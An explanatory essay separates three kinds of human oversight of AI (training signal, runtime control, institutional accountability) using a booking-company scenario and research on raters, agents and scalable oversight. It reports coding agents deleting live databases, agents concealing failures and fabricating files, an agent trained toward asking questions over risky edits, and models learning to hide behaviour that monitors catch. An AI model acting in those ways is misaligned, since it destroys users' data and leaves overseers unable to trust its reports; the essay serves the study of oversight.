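# Human oversight of AI as training signal, runtime control and institutional accountability

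## What people mean by human oversight of AI

Human oversight of AI is any arrangement in which people monitor, judge or correct an AI system or those who run it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, software companies ask their customers to practise it, and researchers in fields from engineering to law study it. The term does not refer to the same activity in all these cases.

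An overseer of AI is anyone who does at least one of three jobs. Some overseers supply a training signal by giving labels, comparisons or ratings that developers use to change how a model behaves in future. Others exercise runtime control by approving, watching or halting what a system does while it operates. Institutional accountability comes later, when an outside body demands an explanation from the organisation behind the system, judges it and imposes consequences.

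Published definitions tend to cover only part of this ground. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Its framework covers a radiologist who corrects one report, a designer who retrains a drifting system and a compliance officer who enforces the rules, but it hardly covers someone who rated a model's answers before anyone used the model. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) covers only systems in operation and excludes audits after the fact. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) counts labelling data as one way of being "in the loop". Each choice is defensible, but a finding from one of these papers may not hold for an overseer who does a different job.

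### Three origins of "human in the loop"

The "loop" in "human in the loop" comes from control engineering. A controller measures something, compares it with a target, makes an adjustment and measures again. A thermostat does this without a person, but a worker who reads a gauge and turns a valve is part of the loop. As automation took over routine adjustments in aircraft, power stations and chemical plants, the operator's job shifted towards watching the process to prevent harm. Sometimes the process runs by itself and the operator steps in when something looks wrong. Sometimes it carries out one instruction, reports the result and waits for the next.

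In the debate over autonomous weapons, human oversight came to include the question of who decides to use force. In a November 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, Bonnie Docherty classified weapons by the role a human plays in firing them. With a human in the loop, a person must start the attack; with a human on the loop, a person can abort it; and with a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks without human action. That same month, the US Department of Defense issued a directive calling for weapons designed to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without specifying how much judgement is appropriate. Baum and Laux note that in this setting the difference between "in" and "on" the loop is relevant to whether an attack is lawful.

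In machine learning, the human in the loop is an annotator who labels data, for example by marking which photographs contain a tumour or which emails are spam. In a method called active learning, the program selects the examples on which its predictions are least certain and sends only those to the annotator. Nothing dangerous happens while the annotator decides, but the answer matters because it changes what the model does later.

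These meanings have since merged. Mitchell and colleagues describe the user of a present-day AI system as having all these roles. The user must prevent accidents and authorise serious actions, and their clicks may also become training data. Baum and Laux complain that one term now covers both an annotator answering a program's queries and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. They suggest asking what happens if the person does nothing. A gate is a point at which nothing happens until a person approves. A switch is a person's power to stop or change a process that otherwise runs without them. An influential older scale of automation puts a machine that acts only on approval one step below a machine that allows a short time for a veto. This treats the difference as a matter of degree, but if the engineer responsible is away, only the machine with the veto period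 will act.

### How human comparisons train a model

A language model is first trained on a very large amount of writing to predict the next piece of text. At that stage, it will continue a useless answer as easily as a helpful one. To make it favor helpful answers, developers use raters, the overseers who supply training signal. A rater compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. This is easier than writing the ideal answer, and people agree more readily on which of two answers is better than on whether an answer deserves six or seven out of ten.

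The developers then use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts which answer a rater would prefer. From there the process can run without the raters. The main model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training procedure adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers call the whole method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

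Training on human ratings applies a small amount of human judgement, including its mistakes, to many more cases. If raters prefer a confident explanation to a correct one, training makes confident explanations more common, even in conversations that no rater will read. Developers can reward success directly, without human raters, where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding. Some now use another AI model to compare responses.

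### What an agent is

Unlike a chatbot, which stops after it answers, an agent carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions. Its developers place a language model inside software that can read files, run commands or search the web. The model serves as the controller in the control engineer's loop. The software feeds it the result of each action, and it produces the next one, until the task ends.

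Overseeing an agent differs considerably from overseeing a chatbot, because a chatbot's wrong answer does no damage until somebody relies on it, whereas an agent can delete files, expose private data or move money before anyone has read its output. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents also generate plans, commands and reports faster than a person can review them, and that developers cannot list every possible failure in advance because agents are meant to handle tasks that nobody spelled out step by step. Many agents therefore pause during a task to request approval, but users who see enough of these requests stop reading them closely, a habit known as approval fatigue.

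### A rater, an engineer and a reviewer

Suppose a company sells appointment-booking software and trains its own coding agent to maintain it. During training, the company pays raters to compare pairs of patches, or proposed code changes. One rater gets two patches for a bug that lets two customers book the same slot. One is three lines long, and the other is longer, with tidy comments and a reassuring explanation. She has a few minutes to choose, picks the longer one, and will never learn what difference her choice made.

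Months later an engineer sets the agent to clearing duplicate customer records. The agent's next command would change the live database that customers are using, so the software displays the command and waits for the engineer's approval, as the company requires. This is the engineer's thirtieth such request of the afternoon. He reads the agent's summary, glances at the command and approves it. Some of the deleted records turn out not to be duplicates, and the booking service goes down for a day.

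After the outage, a reviewer from a regulator that can fine the company asks who authorised the command and what the screen showed him when he did. She also asks who gave the agent access to the live database and who decided that one approval was enough.

Real incidents come close to this. In April 2026, as Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus model wiped the data while handling a routine task. No human had approved the deletion, so nobody was in the engineer's role when the agent acted.

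An interruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025 illustrates the difficulty reviewers face. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* cites a Financial Times report, based on people familiar with the incident, that Amazon's coding agent Kiro set out to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working in. AWS blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. Both accounts can be true, since an agent can take a destructive step because a person configured its access badly. The Decoder added that the engineers involved had not needed a second person's approval, which the company would normally require. Amazon stressed that the event was very limited and affected only a service that customers use to track their cloud spending. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon also studied the incident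 through its internal error-review process, which may well be a good way to learn, but institutional accountability, in the sense used here, requires an outsider who can question the company and insist on a reply.

### The research on people who oversee machines

Most of what is known about people in the engineer's position comes from two overlapping fields, human factors and human-computer interaction. Human factors researchers study how people perform inside technical systems, and how equipment, procedures and workloads can fit the limits of human attention, memory and stamina. Their field developed around cockpits and control rooms. Human-computer interaction researchers study how people use computers, and how interface design changes what they notice, understand and do. Researchers in both fields run experiments, put people in simulators, interview them at work and review logs of their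 clicks.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Later researchers found that situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them and what it implies, drops when people move from doing a task to watching it. They also documented automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

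Similar patterns have appeared with coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu, who found experienced developers treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assuming that code was correct once it passed its tests. One remedy in the same literature is to have people record their own decision before they see the machine's. This reduces over-reliance, though early evidence suggests that users like such systems less.

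Mitchell and colleagues conclude from all this that "oversight degrades the overseer". That claim is sweeping, and the evidence for its separate parts is better than the evidence for the whole. Some of the evidence comes from people who wrote essays with an AI system's help, a task quite different from approving a database command as an engineer. Applying that evidence to engineers assumes transfer, meaning that a finding made with one set of systems and people still holds for another.

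### Why the findings might not carry over

Some AI safety researchers worry that findings about how people oversee today's AI may not apply to superhuman systems, which outperform human experts on the task being overseen. They argue that existing studies mostly involve errors a competent person could catch with enough time and attention, whereas a superhuman system would make errors that no amount of attention reveals. Findings about attention, interfaces and fatigue would then be of little help in overseeing it.

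That seems most threatening for the rater, who only judges which patch is better and has little else to offer if the agent's code is beyond her. The engineer's position is less clear. He can ask whether a command deletes anything, whether a backup exists and whether the job could wait until morning, even if he can't write code as well as the agent. Pilots have long supervised autopilots that hold a course more steadily than they can. But a pilot knows what altitude the aircraft should be at, while the engineer may know what the command is for only from the agent's own summary.

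The reviewer spends most of her time on people and paperwork. She asks who had access, who signed, and whether anyone ignored a warning. These questions are about an organisation, so they stay much the same however capable the agent becomes. But she can be misled too, since an agent may have written the logs she reads, and Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents concealed their failures and fabricated files. Still, a widening capability gap, the distance between a system's ability on a task and its overseer's, is unlikely to damage all three jobs equally.

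On some tasks, AI agents can already produce more work than people have time to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such progress is usually measured by time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), found that public models were improving quickly at work that matters for AI research and becoming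 harder to measure. Agents are also typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an engineer may have only an hour to check days of work.

Agents' abilities are uneven, though. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November in which agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Tasks that call for judgement are harder still. METR's staff scored AI-designed evaluations and found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are getting better at designing evaluations, however. METR rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar",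 while those of a year earlier had fallen clearly below it.

This unevenness matters to the rater because the longest time horizons come from tasks that a program can score automatically, and on those tasks she can use the program's score as well as her own judgment. She can run a test to check whether a patch stops the double bookings, but not whether the next engineer will be able to understand the code. A good rater may still judge that better than the agent can.

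## How to tell the three roles apart

The rater, the engineer and the reviewer at the booking company could all read the same patch and form the same opinion of it, but their jobs would still differ because each person's opinion leads to a different result. Four questions distinguish the jobs.

| | Training signal | Runtime control | Institutional accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the person's input act on? | The model's future behaviour | A single action by a working system, or a run of them | The organisation behind the system |
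| When does it act? | Before the behaviour it shapes, often by months | Usually before or during the action | Usually after the action |
| What does it produce? | A parameter update, meaning a change to the numbers inside the model that determine its output | A permission, a correction or a stop | A judgement with consequences, such as a fine |
| What must the person understand? | Which answer is better | What this action will do here, and whether anyone can undo it | Who decided what, on what information, and under which rules |

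Anyone who can trace where a decision goes can fill in the first three rows without knowing whether the people involved are competent. The last row concerns their competence, which is what a widening capability gap would undermine.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer looks for evidence of trouble among much that is harmless. Understanding can fail because the evidence never reaches the overseer, because she doesn't notice it, or because she misinterprets it. The engineer who approved the deletion had the command on his screen but barely looked at it, so he failed to notice the evidence. The rater did look at both patches, so if she chose wrongly, she misinterpreted them, and a better display might not have helped.

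Manheim and Homewood (2025) set a higher standard in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They expect an overseer to know a system's inputs and outputs, its parts and how they interact, and how the whole responds to change. Instruments can supply some of this knowledge, as a speedometer does for a driver. Hardly anyone could oversee a large language model by that standard. But it seems too high for the engineer, who can refuse the deletion of live customer records without any theory of how the agent works. An effective overseer also needs more than knowledge. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), a report on a 2025 research seminar, adds power over the system, self-control and suitable intentions.

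Baum and Laux suggest testing whether a person's understanding is her own by asking whether she could have reached the same judgement without the system. A judge who reads a computer's risk score alongside the case file could have. A clinician who has worked for years with an intensive-care warning system perhaps could not have, because its predictions have shaped her sense of which patients are in danger, and still do even when she overrides an alert. Baum and Laux call the judge's arrangement complementary and the clinician's hybrid. An engineer who knows a command's purpose only from the agent's summary is closer to the clinician, and is therefore a poor independent check.

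### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux define gates and switches relative to a decision process, which turns inputs into an output that takes effect. A gate, or person "in the loop", is needed on every path to such an output. A switch, or person "on the loop", is not needed on any default path, but can prevent, change or override the output, and can alter the process itself.

The engineer is therefore a gate for the deletion command, even if he pays little attention, because a mandatory sign-off is still a gate after it becomes routine. If the software instead ran every command immediately and gave him a stop button, he would be a switch. If he then let a harmless command run, he would have no effect on it, but his presence would still be useful if he would have stopped a harmful one.

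One person can be both a gate and a switch, depending on the process, so calling someone "in the loop" without naming the process is close to meaningless. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change, which makes her a gate. It chooses its own way around traffic unless she overrides it, which makes her a switch. In an emergency it brakes before she can react, so she has no say at that moment, although she may be able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand.

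Their definition of a *human overseer* is stricter. The person must be systematically prepared to monitor and intervene, and in a position to do both, so as to reduce the risks substantially. Baum and Laux conclude that oversight always requires a switch, and that somebody who merely clicks "approve" is not an overseer. They are right to warn against rubber-stamping, but on their account even an engineer who studies each command before approving it is an overseer only if he also holds a second, corrective position. That is a strange result, given how carefully he checks. It is simpler to call both the gate and the switch runtime control and measure how well each works, for instance by the false-approval rate, the share of wrong outputs or actions that an overseer accepts as right.

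Gates also exist outside runtime control. A training run may be unable to continue without fresh labels, and a company may be unable to sell a product without a licence. Somebody who is a gate could therefore hold any of the three roles, and which one she holds depends on what she lets through.

### When the correction comes

Baum and Laux divide switches by timing. A synchronous overseer watches the system and can intervene at once. An asynchronous overseer reads the logs daily or weekly and changes how the system behaves from then on, perhaps by having it retrained. Anticipatory oversight means setting limits and escalation rules before a system acts, then revising them after inspecting what it did. Baum and Laux class even a daily batch review as synchronous if the company holds back the decisions until somebody has reviewed them, because the reviewer can still stop a decision before it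 takes effect.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes tutors who read transcripts of students' conversations with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers. This counts as asynchronous oversight. A paid rater who gave identical feedback before the system went into service would not count, because Baum and Laux consider only systems in operation. Yet if a developer trained the model on both sets of feedback, the tutor's and the rater's would affect it in the same way.

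Manheim and Homewood divide the roles differently. They borrow from research on company boards, in which control means the capacity to start, limit or end an action, and oversight means watching what others do. For AI, they use *control* for operational measures before or during a system's use, and *oversight* for anything that comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance. By these definitions the engineer exercises control and the reviewer exercises oversight, which is close to ordinary usage. But Manheim and Homewood also count reinforcement learning from human feedback as control, because it keeps a model from giving answers it could otherwise give. That puts the rater in the same category as the engineer, even though their work is so different that a study of how engineers handle approvals would do little to improve rating. The engineer approves a single command, while the rater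 helps to shape every patch the agent will write.

Their distinction also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For example, an inspector might reject faulty goods at the end of an automated production line. Managers can describe the inspector as overseeing the production line, or treat the two as a single system with a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood accept either description, and note that the choice can affect how managers run the factory. The four questions lead to the same answer under both descriptions. The inspector accepts or rejects each item before it leaves the factory, so if an AI system runs the production line, she exercises runtime control.

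Timing is the least reliable of the four questions when used alone. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan, the applicant appeals, and an employee reverses the refusal. Manheim and Homewood class such appeals as remedial oversight because they come after the event. But the employee changes the outcome for one customer and doesn't judge the bank, so her work is best seen as late runtime control rather than institutional accountability.

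### Layers inside an organisation

Gaube and colleagues' framework places the radiologist, the system designer and the compliance officer in three different layers of an organisation. The real-time layer covers single outputs, the systemic layer covers patterns across many tasks, and the compliance layer covers legal and contractual duties. In their hospital example, a governance committee can restrict a diagnostic tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and inform the vendor.

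This is probably more useful than the three roles for a hospital deciding whom to appoint, because it accounts for the fact that the person who sees a problem often can't fix it and has to pass it on. But the compliance layer differs from institutional accountability. Gaube and colleagues' compliance officer works in the hospital whose system she checks. She can demand retraining based on patients' reports, but she can't fine her employer, who may be able to dismiss her.

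No one in the hospital is a rater either, and other classifications also leave raters out. The five roles in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) are operator, maintainer, reviewer, coordinator and auditor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds to the familiar approver and monitor a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) mentions institutional oversight but is about people watching a system as it runs.

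### Why alignment researchers start with training

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, tend to start where those schemes stop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. For systems that knowingly act against their developers' intentions, the plan starts with obtaining good oversight and using it to train the model. The paper uses AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to illustrate how hard it is for a person to judge a move by a much stronger player.

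Shah and colleagues propose amplified oversight, in which AI systems help the human judge. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's work, including errors the judge would have missed. The aim is a training signal as good as the one she could give if she understood all the system's reasons for its output and had unlimited time to think. Monitoring comes later in the plan, as a second line of defence in case training fails. Governance is outside the plan's scope, although they consider it at least as important. Their account mentions all three roles, but they use "oversight" mainly for the training signal, which the other schemes leave out.

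They also give a reason for keeping training and monitoring apart. If developers train a model on what a monitor catches, the model may learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

Most researchers call this field scalable oversight, meaning methods, usually AI-assisted, for supervising systems that outperform their human judges. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues described it, without mentioning training, as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Usage still varies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats a reliable reward signal as a central challenge of the field, whereas *Calibrating Conservatism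 for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method for systems already in use.

The rater judges what the system produced, and developers use her judgement to correct it, which distinguishes her from someone whose blog posts ended up in the training data. Calling her an overseer is still open to a fair objection, because she can't stop anything and never learns what her choice did. Gaube and colleagues also require oversight to be deliberate, with people assigned to it and trained for it, and a rater who thinks of her work as piecework may not be overseeing anything in that sense. As a reasonable compromise, Mitchell and colleagues allow training on people's preferences to be part of an oversight system only if someone audits the approvals against an independent measure of how good the oversight was.

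Because "oversight" can mean either a training signal or runtime control, two researchers can agree that "human oversight is failing" and mean different failures. One may have watched operators miss alarms, and the other may have found judges rewarding wrong answers. Some work falls between the two uses. *Comprehension Audits* reports finding no literature on how people could oversee very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated AI research.

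### An approval that becomes a label

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains a model called Tab on users' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how these decisions become training data. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the company needs only an hour and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training.

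In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor trained a model with a more complicated version of this reward. It made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

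The four questions have two sets of answers for the keystroke. It immediately admits one suggestion into one file, so it is runtime control, with the programmer as the gate. Within hours it also helps to change the model for everybody, so it is a training signal too. No fourth role is necessary, but the keystroke has to be counted under both roles, because accepting a suggestion can be the right decision for the file and still give the model a bad label. A programmer might sensibly accept a suggestion that she means to half rewrite, since it saves her some typing. She has no reason to consider whether the model should produce more like it.

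Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, part of the reward depended on the agent's edits. Asking a clarifying question instead of editing carried no risk of a penalty, so training began to favour questions over risky edits. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor's staff had not noticed the trend and changed the reward. A user who answered one of those questions could not see the trend from her own screen.

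At the booking company, the engineer's approvals may also be training labels, depending on what the company does with its logs. He may not know whether they are.

### Blocking a release and withdrawing a system

The power to block a release can be runtime control or institutional accountability. If the coding agent must wait for an engineer's approval before publishing an update to the booking software, the engineer exercises runtime control over one of the agent's actions. If the law requires a regulator to license a new model before a company can sell it, that is institutional accountability, even though it comes before any harm, because the regulator is an outside body that demands evidence from the company, judges it and can refuse the license.

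The harder case is a company's own safety reviewer with the power to delay a launch. She does much the same work as the licensing authority and needs to know the same things, such as which tests the developers ran and which they left out, but she works inside the company, and the people whose work she judges may decide her pay. This difference does not justify a fourth role, because the existing roles already cover what she acts on, what she produces and what she has to understand. She provides institutional accountability without the independence, so evidence that outside regulators change how companies behave should not be taken as evidence that she does too. Runtime control cannot replace her. *Comprehension Audits* points out that the techniques developers use to contain untrustworthy agents include no checkpoint for deciding when the risks of automated AI research have become excessive.

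When a regulator orders a company to withdraw a running system, the order is institutional accountability and the shutdown is runtime control. Baum and Laux's definition of a switch might include the order, since a switch can alter a whole process as well as a single output. But the regulator usually issues the order after an investigation, and the company's staff shut the system down. The official who signs the order needs grounds that would survive a legal challenge, while the person who carries it out needs to know which servers to stop and what else will stop with them. The hospital's clinical lead is a switch because she can suspend a diagnostic tool on her own authority.

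If a law allowed the regulator to disable the system remotely, one official would hold both roles and would need both kinds of knowledge.

### Red-teaming before launch

Red-teamers attack a system to find out how it fails, for instance by trying to talk it into helping with a crime. Shah and colleagues propose giving them advantages over a real attacker, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might put in far more effort. A good red-teamer has to imagine failures that the developers did not. Manheim and Homewood list the usual ways of falling short, including concentrating on the failures that are easiest to test.

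They class red-teaming as both preventative and active oversight, and add that prevention ultimately requires control. The four questions lead to a similar conclusion. A red-teamer produces a finding, not an update, a permission or a sanction, so the system remains as dangerous as it was until developers or a regulator act on the finding. Developers can turn it into training examples, use it to restrict what the system may do, or postpone the launch, and a regulator can cite it against the company.

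It seems better to treat red-teamers as suppliers of evidence to the three roles than to make gathering evidence a fourth role, which would include everybody who notices anything. At the seminar that Langer and colleagues report on, Motahhare Eslami described ordinary users who investigate and publicise the harm that algorithms do, and who often find problems that formal audits miss. Their work is valuable, but they can't make a company answer them, so they too seem better treated as suppliers of evidence. In each case, it seems best to ask who is obliged to act on what they find.

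### Written principles and the case for a fourth role

Developers can write down a set of principles and have an AI model compare answers by them, instead of collecting a human comparison for every pair. They then train the main model on the AI's judgements. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022. According to *Calibrating Conservatism*, Constitutional AI showed that written principles can partly replace continuous human judgement.

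The principles belong with training signal because they lead to a parameter update that changes the model's future behaviour, although an AI rater now stands between the person and the model. The person who writes the principles may never compare two patches. She instead needs to understand how an AI rater will apply her sentences to cases she has not imagined. If she had written "prefer the better-explained patch", the AI rater might have picked the long one with the reassuring explanation, as the human rater did, and then made the same choice thousands of times.

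This resembles anticipatory oversight, but much of it doesn't meet Baum and Laux's conditions. The limits must apply to a live process in a particular setting, and someone must be able to revise them after seeing how the system behaves. A list of things a hospital's agent may not do would qualify if staff amend it as problems come up, but general principles that a developer fixes before launch are ordinary design.

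The strongest candidate for a fourth role is therefore the rule-setter, much like the person "over the loop" in *Data Governance*. Rule-setters write the raters' instructions, decide which commands need approval, and draft the standards that a regulator enforces. But each set of rules takes effect through a different role, so a single category for rule-setters would again group people whose work has little in common. It is better to distinguish, within each role, between judging cases and writing the rules for them. This distinction also limits what research on raters can establish. A person who can no longer tell which of two patches is better may still be able to say what a good patch has to do, but she would then need a way to check whether the AI rater was applying her criteria as she meant them.

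## The argument that research on today's AI users will not transfer

The non-transfer argument, which holds that findings about today's overseers will not carry over to superhuman systems, has three premises:

1. Current studies observe people who could check the system's output if they had enough time.
2. People will be unable to check the output of superhuman systems.
3. What makes oversight work depends on people being able to check.

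If all three are true, a study of how engineers catch a coding agent's mistakes is a poor guide to how anyone would catch a superhuman agent's mistakes.

Parts of this argument have been published. Some alignment researchers have complained that much of their field works on techniques that may succeed now but will predictably fail for superhuman systems. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which needs raters who can tell good answers from bad ones. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, similarly pointed out that supervising systems that outperform people is hard to study before such systems exist. But the complaint is about training techniques, and Bowman and colleagues responded to the difficulty by designing an experiment. Neither statement implies that studies of approval screens or audits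 are worthless, so anyone who concludes that they are has to defend premise 3 separately.

Premises 1 and 2 establish only that the people studied are in a different situation from people overseeing superhuman systems. Almost any study differs in some way from the setting where its results will be used. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that researchers tend to list such differences as threats and rarely state the conditions under which a result would carry over anyway. They suggest that researchers look prudent when they list threats but invite criticism when they state assumptions. Premise 3 is needed to explain why this difference matters.

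### Whether people in current studies can check

Experimenters need to know the right answers to score participants, which makes premise 1 seem plausible, but the participants may have no way to work those answers out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews experiments in which an AI system recommends a decision, often with an explanation, and a person makes the final choice. In 24 of the 29 entries in its table, the explanation did not let the person verify the recommendation. Several of these tasks involved predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, where extra time would not have helped because nobody can look up the answer in advance.

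Some of the systems were also better at the task than the participants. In one group of studies, AI explanations improved people's decisions, but those decisions were never better than the AI's own. Fok and Weld suspect the explanations may simply have persuaded people to trust the system, and consider it naive to call that meaningful oversight.

So premise 1 is true of many studies but not all. The exceptions are still an imperfect substitute for studies of superhuman systems. People can't check predictions about reoffending largely because of chance, which limits the machine as well as the person. They would be unable to check a superhuman system's output because they lack knowledge or skill that the system has.

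Experimenters can create that situation today by recruiting people who know less than the model. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for this in 2021, called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who grade the result at the end. The participants can't be sure that the model is right, but the researchers can use the experts' grades to find out how often the participants were fooled. Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, with encouraging results.

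### Four kinds of finding that might transfer

"The findings will not hold" can mean several things, because one experiment can produce several kinds of finding. Suppose researchers at the booking company compare two approval screens. The old one shows the agent's command and summary, and the new one also lists the records the command would delete.

One finding might be a measured level, such as engineers approving 30% of harmful commands on the old screen. This kind of finding is the most fragile because the figure depends on the commands, the engineers and how busy they were. It could be out of date within a year even if no system became superhuman. Munger's *Knowledge Decays* uses the term "temporal validity" for the general problem of whether social scientists' findings remain true over time.

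Another finding might be that the new screen beats the old one. Such a ranking can hold when both error rates change, but it can also reverse. Fok and Weld argue that explanations tend to make people trust an AI system whether or not it is right. Showing an explanation therefore improves decisions when the system is more accurate than the person, and can make them worse when it is less accurate. If they are right, explanations could start to help as AI improves, even if people get no better at catching its mistakes.

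The researchers might also identify a psychological mechanism such as anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to an answer they saw before forming their own. Anchoring seems likely to transfer because people will be much the same when the systems are better. One of Bowman and colleagues' participants noticed something like it, and found that asking the model for separate facts before the full question helped avoid being primed by a wrong answer. But the remedy may not transfer. Having people record their own decision first helps only if they can reach one worth recording, and a rater who understands neither patch would be recording a guess.

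Finally, the experimental method can transfer even if its past results are out of date, because researchers can run it again on each new model. However, sandwiching needs experts who can grade the results, and there may be nobody to grade a task where the system outperforms every expert. Bowman and colleagues hope to develop techniques before systems reach that point that are reliable enough to work on the first attempt without expert feedback. They acknowledge that their experiment was easier than the real problem in several ways. For example, participants learned the correct answer after each question, and the questions were of a multiple-choice type common on the web, so training had partly prepared the model for them.

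### Four conditions that change as AI improves

Whether a finding transfers also depends on what has changed. The non-transfer argument focuses on the capability gap, and good evidence shows that the gap matters. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. MIT's Sloan business school reported that combinations were most promising on tasks where people outperform AI. A study of a weak system could therefore find that adding a person helps, while a study of a strong one finds the opposite, even if the people are the same.

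As AI improves, it will also produce more work, and faster. Engineers who are short of time will miss mistakes they are able to understand. Existing research on fatigue and attention therefore seems to become more relevant, because the failures it describes will become more common.

Training on human approval can also optimise an AI against its overseers without anyone intending it, because it discourages the mistakes that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss. In a typical experiment, nobody has selected the AI's mistakes for getting past the participants. A detection rate measured in such an experiment would then overstate how often people catch the trained system's mistakes, even if that system made no more mistakes than before.

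The last condition is how soon and how clearly errors show up, which is separate from the capability gap. The deletion at the booking company took the service down for a day, so everyone knew about it. A patch that slightly favours some customers over others might go unnoticed for years, even though any competent engineer could understand it. Overseers also learn about their own judgement from errors they can see, which is partly why revealing the answers made Bowman and colleagues' experiment easier.

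These four conditions don't have to worsen together. The booking company could slow its agent down, or stop training it on engineers' approvals, without making it less capable.

### Moving a result to new conditions

Statisticians have a way to work out how much a result should change when conditions do. Pearl and Bareinboim call the problem transportability. They imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall result would be wrong for New York. But if the effect at each age is the same in both cities, researchers can correct for the difference with this formula:

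`P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)`

Here *x* is the treatment, *y* is the outcome and *z* is the age group. `do(x)` means that the experimenters set the treatment rather than letting people choose it. The asterisk marks New York. The formula multiplies the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population and adds up the products.

The same formula works for oversight. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *x* be the approval screen, *y* an engineer's detection of an error, and *z* whether a person could check the faulty output. Suppose that, compared with the old screen, the new one raises detection by 20 percentage points on checkable outputs and by nothing on uncheckable ones. Applying the formula to each screen and subtracting gives the overall gain:

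| Share of faulty outputs that people can check | Calculation | Gain in detection |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 | 16 points |
| 10% | 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0 | 2 points |

The two underlying results, gains of 20 and 0 points, stayed the same. The overall gain fell from 16 points to 2 only because the mix of outputs changed. Someone who knew only the overall gain would wrongly conclude that the finding had failed to transfer. A study that reports the two results separately is therefore much more useful for predicting the future than one that reports only the average.

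Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, reanalyzes an experiment in Northern Uganda that gave cash grants to groups of young adults who had applied for help with a business or vocational training. The grants led to about 337 extra hours of training per person. When Huang reweighted the participants by characteristics such as age, gender and education to match the rest of Northern Uganda, the estimate fell to about 207 hours.

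The formula also clarifies the non-transfer argument. Premise 1 is that the experiment contained only checkable outputs. Premise 2 is that the checkable share under `P*(z)` is at or near zero. Premise 3 implies that the screen does little or nothing for uncheckable outputs.

### When the formula fails

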